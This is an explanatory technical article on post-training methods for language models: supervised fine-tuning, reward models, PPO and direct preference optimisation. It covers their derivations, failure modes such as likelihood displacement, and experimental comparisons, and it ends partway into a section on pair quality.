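# Direct preference optimisation and self-play fine-tuning: how they work and what data and compute they need

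## Training a language model on demonstrations and preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, and self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), published in 2024, are methods for improving a language model after its main training. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one approved and one rejected. SPIN needs only good answers, because it treats the model's own earlier answers as the rejected ones. Both methods developed from a longer procedure that uses human raters and reinforcement learning, and they are hard to understand without knowing that procedure.

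In the main stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) puts the collection used for Meta's Llama 3 at more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it is much less reliable at answering a question the way a user wants. Developers correct this with further, far smaller rounds of training.

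Developers often want a domain-specific model, which is a language model adapted to the tasks of one field, such as reading company accounts, perhaps with some loss of its other abilities. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe two basic ways to adapt a pre-trained model, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting leaves the model unchanged. The developer writes the field's rules, and maybe a few worked examples, into the text that accompanies every question. Retrieval extends prompting by using a program to search a document collection for relevant passages and add them to the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. LoRA, a variant of fine-tuning that needs less compute, instead trains a small set of added weights.

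Retrieval suits facts that change or need a citation, because documents are easy to replace. Fine-tuning is useful for ways of working that are easier to show through many examples than to describe in instructions. A developer can use all three methods at once.

### The probability of an answer

Given a prompt and the answer so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in Llama 3. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer of $m$ tokens and $\pi$ for the model:

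$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\times\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\times\dots\times\pi(y_m \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{m-1})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. All the training described here moves probability from some answers to others.

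The product of many token probabilities is tiny. A 300-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a probability of about $10^{-29}$, and a computer would round the probability of a much longer answer to zero. Logarithms avoid this by turning the product into a sum, which gives the same answer a log-probability of about −67. DPO and SPIN both use differences in log-probability between two models. If one model gives an answer a log-probability of −67 and another gives it −65, the second assigns it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability. Log-probability alone does not measure quality, because every extra token lowers it, so a long, excellent answer normally has a far lower log-probability than a short, poor one.

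### Supervised fine-tuning and its limits

The simplest further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It requires demonstrations, meaning prompts that each come with one good answer, written by a person or a stronger model. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The loss usually includes only the answer's tokens, so the model does not learn to write prompts. A demonstrated token adds 0.22 to the loss if the model already gives it a probability of 0.8, and 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Training therefore changes the model most where its own continuation would have differed from the demonstration.

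The UltraChat demonstrations recur throughout this literature. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, built the dataset by having two copies of OpenAI's ChatGPT talk to each other, with one instructed to play the user. This produced about 1.5 million dialogues covering questions about the world, writing tasks and work on existing texts. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, first ran SFT on the entire dataset. Because SFT copies the flaws in its demonstrations, their model made capitalisation errors and opened answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation, filtered out the unwanted replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues, now widely used as UltraChat200k.

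After a model's first pass through such a set, further passes add little. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), Chen, Deng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on UltraChat200k for three epochs (complete passes through the data). The second and third epochs added less than 1% to its average on six standard benchmarks. More passes can make a model worse. *PLLuM* (2025) describes fine-tuning one of a family of Polish models for five epochs. The model's overlap with reference answers peaked at the second or third epoch, depending on the measure, and then collapsed. The developers diagnosed overfitting, where a model fits its training examples more closely but does worse on new ones, and limited later runs to two or three epochs.

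The loss partly explains this. Each pass raises the probability of the same tokens, and there is less to gain as those probabilities approach 1. The loss also has no term for the answers the model itself writes, so training makes the demonstrations more likely without marking any particular answer as bad. Chen and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model's answers were still clearly worse than the demonstrations for the same prompts, and SPIN is designed to use that gap.

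How soon repetition stops helping varies widely, though. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the loss on held-out examples worsened after one epoch, but human ratings kept improving with more epochs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports runs in which models overfit only after 64 repetitions, but these models had been pre-trained only briefly.

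The strongest counter-evidence comes from training on long reasoning traces, the written steps by which a model reaches an answer. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of weight updates at 51,200 and varied how many different traces they used. The open model Olmo 3 7B averaged 39% on hard mathematics and science questions after 32 epochs on 1,600 traces, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200 traces. Much of the difference is probably due to the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit, which it did in about 89% of attempts after 32 epochs but only 24% after one.

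Even here the gains stopped once the model could predict nearly every token of its training set. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after eight epochs and had dropped to 12% by 128. Kopiczko and colleagues tentatively suggest that this kind of SFT brings out abilities the pre-trained model already had more than it teaches new ones. If they are right, a small set of demonstrations can't be relied on to give a domain-specific model knowledge that its base model lacks.

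### Comparing answers instead of writing them

Demonstrations are also expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues also consider demonstrations the more expensive kind of data. Someone who would struggle to summarise a contract can often see which of two summaries left out the termination clause. A single ranking also yields many comparisons. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which produces six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

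Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data is needed because nobody can write down a precise loss function for what people want from an answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists some of its flaws: preferences drift during labelling, they depend on framing, and on complex material they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Collecting preferences also saves less in a specialist field, because whoever judges the answers needs to know the field.

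Another language model can judge answers more cheaply than people can. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the second dataset that recurs in this literature, has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers in one prompt, which made its scoring more consistent. Tunstall and colleagues turned the scores into preference pairs by taking the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. This gave more variety and a harder task than always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer. The version that Chen and colleagues describe has about 62,000 pairs, none of them judged by a human.

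Tunstall and colleagues also found that top-ranked answers improved a model when paired with worse answers for DPO, but not when used alone for SFT. Their starting model, Mistral 7B after one epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k, scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. Another epoch of SFT, on the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers, lowered the score to 6.19. One epoch of DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 7.00.

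The result deserves some caution because GPT-4 both ranked the training data and scored the test, and because DPO's lead over the starting model on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, was well within the margin of error. But the order of the stages does seem to matter. When the team skipped SFT and applied DPO directly to the pre-trained model, the model scored 4.76 and had not learned the format of a conversation.

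### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Before DPO, learning from comparisons usually took three stages, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point. The first is SFT. In the second, the SFT model writes pairs of answers, people mark the better answer in each pair, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$, instead of a next token.

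A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the choices. The probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards, $d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$:

$$P(\text{judge prefers } y_w) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log\sigma(d)$ over the labelled pairs, where $d$ is the preferred answer's reward minus the other's. If the model scores the preferred answer 3 and the other 1, the loss is 0.13; if it reverses the scores, the loss is 2.13. Since every answer gets one fixed number, the formula cannot represent circular preferences,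 such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Reward models make plenty of mistakes. The one that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and several other datasets picked the answer that people preferred 71% of the time, averaged over four collections of human judgments. This is why the third stage needs a brake. Reinforcement learning has the policy write answers, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards the answers that score well. Left to run, it would move towards any answer that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

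$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, with each answer weighted by its probability under the policy. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

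Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each 50%. A policy that gives A 90% has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. The constant β decides how much that costs:

| Policy's probability of A | KL divergence | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
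| 90% | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

At β = 0.1 the policy does best by writing A almost every time. At β = 1 it does best by writing A about 73% of the time, because a higher share would increase the drift penalty by more than it increased the reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring reply.

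There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the training program estimates both terms from samples. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each update and trains another model, the critic, to predict rewards partway through an answer. A run thus involves four models (policy, reference, reward model and critic), and the policy has to keep generating new text throughout. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce this pipeline in the open, and most open models that were considered aligned had only been through SFT. DPO keeps the comparisons and the reference model, and replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss.

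## The 2023 DPO experiments: learning directly from approved and rejected answers

Reinforcement learning with a reward model slowly moves a policy towards the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. A formula known before DPO gives the policy with that balance exactly, for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues reversed the formula to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one. They could therefore train a policy until its implied reward agreed with the judges' choices, without having it generate text during training.

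### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts from the objective of the reinforcement-learning stage, average reward minus β times the KL divergence. KL is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit into one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means the average over answers written by the policy. Dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation. Because $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can also move inside the logarithm:

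$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{u(x,y)}\right]\qquad\text{with}\quad u(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and $u$, which is the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. The only obstacle is that the multiplied values no longer add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, fixes that and leaves over only a term, $-\log Z(x)$, that does not depend on the policy. The divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

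$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula can be checked against the earlier example, in which answer A had a reward of 1, answer B had a reward of 0, and the reference model gave each a 50% probability. At β = 1, the formula multiplies A's 0.5 by $e$, which gives 1.36, and leaves B at 0.5. Dividing both by their sum gives 73% and 27%, the same split that scored best earlier. At β = 0.1, the multiplier for A is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and A's share rises to 99.995%.

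For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about $10^{51}$ possible answers of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The partition function remains, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. In the two-answer example at β = 1, the log-ratios are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for A and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 for B. Their difference is 1, the same as the original gap in reward.

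Putting this difference into the loss for reward models, with the policy in training in place of the best policy, gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of the answer to the reference model's. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

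Rafailov and colleagues prove that using implicit rewards loses no generality, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt lead to the same choices between answers and the same best policy. In each set of reward functions that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. The derivation also extends to rankings of more than two answers. But the proof concerns what an ideal policy can represent. Real training uses a finite set of pairs, and both main objections to DPO stem from the fact that the loss doesn't directly constrain answers outside that set.

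### What one update does

For each pair a program needs four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and the rejected answer under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so Lambert advises computing its values in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half. The optimiser then moves the policy's weights in the direction

$$\beta\;\times\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\;\times\;\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

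where ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity grows fastest. The bracket is a push that raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The middle factor is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a judge would pick the rejected answer. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore get a strong push, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin get almost none. The constant β scales the whole update.

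The weight proved necessary. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. On Reddit summaries, the resulting model wrote a few sensible words and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit. Without the weight, training keeps lowering the probability of a rejected answer even after it is negligible.

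A worked example with β = 0.1 shows the size of these effects. The log-ratio columns give the change in each answer's log-probability since training began, and the margin is β times the difference between the two columns.

| State of the pair | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
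| Both down | −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and a weight of one half. In the middle row, the chosen answer has become 7.4 times as likely and the rejected answer one-twentieth as likely. At β = 0.5, the same changes would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.076. Training on this pair would nearly stop, which is how a larger β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

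The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so DPO keeps widening the gap throughout training. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant that Lambert covers, instead penalises the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios and a fixed target of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which is the gap in the last two rows of the table, and IPO would shrink any gap larger than that.

### When the approved answer becomes less likely

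The last two rows of the table have the same loss, although in the bottom row both answers are less likely than before training, the chosen one by a factor of 55 and the rejected one by a factor of 8,100. The lost probability must go to other answers, which no one has judged. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

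Several groups had seen the effect before and blamed complications such as long answers, small models or many conflicting examples. Razin and colleagues removed nearly all of these. They trained three open models to say in a single token whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of single-token answers. The chosen token's probability still fell by at least 21 percentage points in every setting. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but this shift was benign because most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

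This happens because of how a model scores the next token. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and multiplies it with another list stored for each token. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the lists for the chosen and rejected tokens. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their lists share cancels out, and the remaining difference can point in almost any direction.

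In an invented example, each token has one number, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. "No" is the approved answer and "Never" the rejected one. "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, so an update of size 1 changes each token's score by 0.5 times its number. "Yes" gains 0.5, "No" loses 0.5 and "Never" loses 0.75. The loss falls because the gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, but only "Yes", the opposite of the approved answer, has gained.

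For longer answers Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^{2}$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. To test the measure, the team ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, was not a useful predictor.

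Razin and colleagues then showed that this can make a safety-trained model refuse unsafe requests less often. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, and marked refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and they used a reward model to choose the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

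These experiments were designed to expose the problem, and Razin and colleagues grant that DPO's record on general instruction-following suggests displacement is often harmless. The risk is greater in tasks with few right answers, such as mathematics and reasoning, because probability that shifts away from a correct answer can easily shift to an incorrect one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at these tasks.

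Similar pairs are only one proposed cause. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that the fall is unavoidable. If the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model writes, as they roughly are after SFT on those same answers, then the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them equals minus a KL divergence, which can't be positive. Any movement away from the reference model therefore lowers the chosen answers' log-probability on average. This argument can't fully explain the fall, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped SFT.

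Ren and Sutherland offer another account, which explains where the lost probability goes. In what they call the squeezing effect, pushing down a rejected answer mostly raises the probability of whatever was already most likely. Suppose three tokens could come next at some point in a rejected answer, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the answer used the 10% one. A training step against that token raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step of size 1 applied directly to the scores, the probabilities become 71%, 26% and 3%. The middle token becomes less likely even though the step was not against it. If the chosen answer needs that token in a similar context, it may become less likely as well.

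The reward for chosen answers can fall during training without meeting Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement. *ACPO* (2026), which proposes a remedy for use in models that answer questions about images, tracks implicit rewards during ordinary DPO. The chosen answers' reward rises briefly and then declines to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward falls to −25. The paper presents this as displacement, but a positive implicit reward means that the chosen answers are still more likely than under the reference model. They have lost only part of their earlier gain in likelihood.

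Choosing better pairs is the remedy that needs the fewest resources. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, DPO increased refusals instead of reducing them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the problem returned when they kept more. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer, also prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

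*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that SLiC-HF, a rival method from around the same time as DPO, already included an SFT term in its loss. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), DPO with an SFT term largely avoided the fall in the chosen answers' probability, though the study had no run without the term for comparison.

Other remedies change the mathematics. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty at the start of the derivation with other measures of drift, and identifies which of them keep the method tractable and stable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* keeps the ordinary loss for clear-cut pairs and uses a gradient-free method for near-ties, where the policy barely separates the two answers.

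It's hard to tell whether any of these variants improves results in general. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 versions of DPO, including the original, on school-level mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. Plain DPO solved 49.8% of the problems. ORPO, which drops the reference model and builds the comparison into the SFT loss, solved 53.9%, and DPOP, which adds a penalty against displacement, solved 53.6%. Neither lead was statistically significant after correcting for the 19 comparisons, but with only five runs per version, the study could easily have missed real gains of a few points.

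The same caution applies to claims that one method is best. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), for example, recommends SimPO as the default for most developers. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.

### What the 2023 experiments measured

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion weights. In the first, they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, had to continue the first two to eight tokens of a film review in a positive tone. After SFT on real reviews, it wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier ranked each set of four, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in all.

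The team made 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO used β values from 0.05 to 5, and PPO had four limits on drift. Every 100 steps they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of drift. It also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself instead of a reward model learned from the pairs. Since both methods optimise the same objective, this is good evidence that DPO did so more efficiently here. We can learn little about human preferences from this result, because the classifier's judgements were always consistent and the pairs came from the model being trained.

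The next task was to summarise Reddit posts. All the methods started from GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, after SFT on human-written summaries. The preferences came from an earlier project in which people had compared summaries by a similar model. GPT-4 judged each method's output against human-written summaries. At a temperature of 0, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At 0, which was PPO's best setting, the model always picks the most likely token. DPO's win rate fell less as the temperature rose, whereas PPO's could fall to the level of the original GPT-J. Further SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the results.

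Because GPT-4's judgements might be unreliable, the team also asked people to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's on 150 posts, usually with two judgements per post. They preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. A simple calculation gives a margin of error of six points either way, or eight if the two judgements of a post count as one, so DPO's lead is probably real but not certain. GPT-4's choices matched the human judges' choices 67% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with one another (65%).

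GPT-4's choices also depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary in 54% of cases when told to consider concision as well as accuracy. When told to judge only which summary covered the main points better, it chose DPO's in 47% of cases, and PPO's more often. Rafailov and colleagues used the first wording for their main results because it matched the human judgements better.

They then gave the same models news articles to summarise, without any further training. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. Both methods did much worse than on Reddit posts, but DPO kept its lead even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without labels. This was a small test of transfer between two kinds of text, and the team called the result initial evidence.

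The last task was dialogue, using 170,000 conversations from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Each ends in two replies, one of which a person preferred. The data came from an unknown model, which the team therefore could not use as the reference. Instead, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the preferred replies and used the result as both the reference model and the starting point. This step is still useful when a developer uses preference pairs from elsewhere, because it brings the reference model closer to the answers in the data.

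With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the chosen replies in the dataset. It roughly matched a method that needs much more compute, in which the model writes 128 replies and a reward model picks the best. The team did not properly compare DPO with PPO. They tried a publicly available PPO model but found no setting in which it beat the base Pythia model, so they used the 128-reply method as a stand-in for PPO.

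The published samples show that this test was noisy. In one, the user asks for 7 plus 2, and the chosen reply in the dataset is 11. The DPO model answers nine, then adds a rambling explanation of an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the dataset's reply and called it accurate.

The experiments showed that DPO, a far simpler method, could match PPO at this scale and on these tasks. It was less clear whether PPO had performed as well as it could, but Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned DPO either, using β = 0.5 for the summaries and 0.1 by default elsewhere.

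### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the most direct challenge to DPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They argue that every policy PPO can arrive at also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minima that PPO would avoid. In their example, the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the only training pair ranks the first answer above the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^{\beta})$, which is lowest when $b$ is zero. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the unjudged third answer 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss. PPO can't arrive at this policy, because the KL penalty for an answer that the reference model never writes is infinite.

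Taken literally, the example proves little about real models, because Rafailov and colleagues' theorem requires a reference probability above zero for every answer, and language models normally satisfy this. But a milder form of the weakness appeared when Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each and labelled only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23%, even though it appeared in no labelled pair. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO generated such answers during training, so the KL penalty applied to them directly.

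Zeng and colleagues, including Stefano Ermon, a co-author of the DPO paper, accept the point. They conclude that the two methods are not equivalent and advise against DPO when the pairs cover the possible answers poorly.

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods, including iterative DPO, on real tasks. In each round of iterative DPO, the current model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and the latest model becomes the reference for the next round.

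| Task and model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety dialogues, Llama 2 7B | Share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming, Code Llama 34B | Solved within five attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Programming contests, Code Llama 34B | Solved with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

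On dialogue, PPO did moderately better than DPO. When GPT-4 compared the two models' replies directly, PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and 28% were ties. On the safety task, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

On the programming contest problems, after one epoch of DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model wrote mostly meaningless code and solved none of them. Likelihood displacement could explain this, since a few wrong tokens can break a program, but Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the correct programs had become less probable. Iterative DPO also did worse than plain SFT on these problems. Noisy labels were not the reason, because program tests labelled its answers almost perfectly.

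Much of DPO's trouble on the safety task came from a mismatch between the starting model and the preference pairs. Starting from a model trained on general instructions, DPO reached only 55.4% safe answers. Training that model on safe answers from the same dataset before applying DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. When Xu and colleagues also removed pairs in which both answers were safe, the rate rose to 95.8%, but the model lost the helpfulness it had just gained because it no longer had examples of one acceptable answer being better than another.

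PPO also needed careful tuning. With a standard set-up and batches of 64 examples, it cut Code Llama's success on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Putting each batch's estimates of answer quality on a common scale brought success back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy added the last two points. This helps explain why the 2023 and 2024 results differ. PPO's best results beat DPO's in Xu and colleagues' tests, but a team had to know which settings to use to get them.

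Later theory suggests that neither DPO nor reinforcement learning is always better. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that the better method depends on what the reward model and the policy are each unable to represent. If both have the same limitations, a version of DPO that collects new pairs during training can outperform both ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning. They also construct a case where the true reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on few features, and a separate reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. This counts against DPO when labels are scarce, though the result comes from a theoretical construction rather than a trained language model.

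Others have tried to fix DPO's weakness on answers that rarely appear in its data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) includes a test with three possible answers, one of which accounts for 93% of the data. DPO does badly because the data contains so little information about the other two. The paper's own method, PEPO, works even when its reference model differs from whatever produced the data. This is useful in principle because developers who download preference pairs rarely know exactly where the answers came from, but a problem with three answers is far simpler than training a language model.

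The choice of data seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8% and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. The paper recommends PPO mainly when the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost and either the pairs cover few kinds of answers or the model has to find solutions that aren't in the data.

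By 2026 researchers largely agreed that DPO and reinforcement learning had different roles in training. Zeng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning is probably necessary to get the most out of a model. Lambert says DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and notes that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Several open models from 2025 still used DPO as one stage of training. Liquid AI, for instance, trained LFM2 with a length-adjusted form of DPO, partly on the model's own answers, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check.

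## Olmo 3 and the quality gap between paired answers

If preference data matters more than the choice between DPO and PPO, developers need to know what makes a good pair. They usually took the chosen answers from the strongest models available. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this is often unnecessary, because a model can improve from pairs in which both answers are worse than its own, as long as one is reliably better than the other. They call this difference in quality the delta.

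They hypothesise that, for some natural sets of pairs, preference training makes the model better than the chosen answers, even though those answers are no better than what the model already writes and SFT on them therefore makes it worse or at best doesn't help.

### Learning from two weak answers

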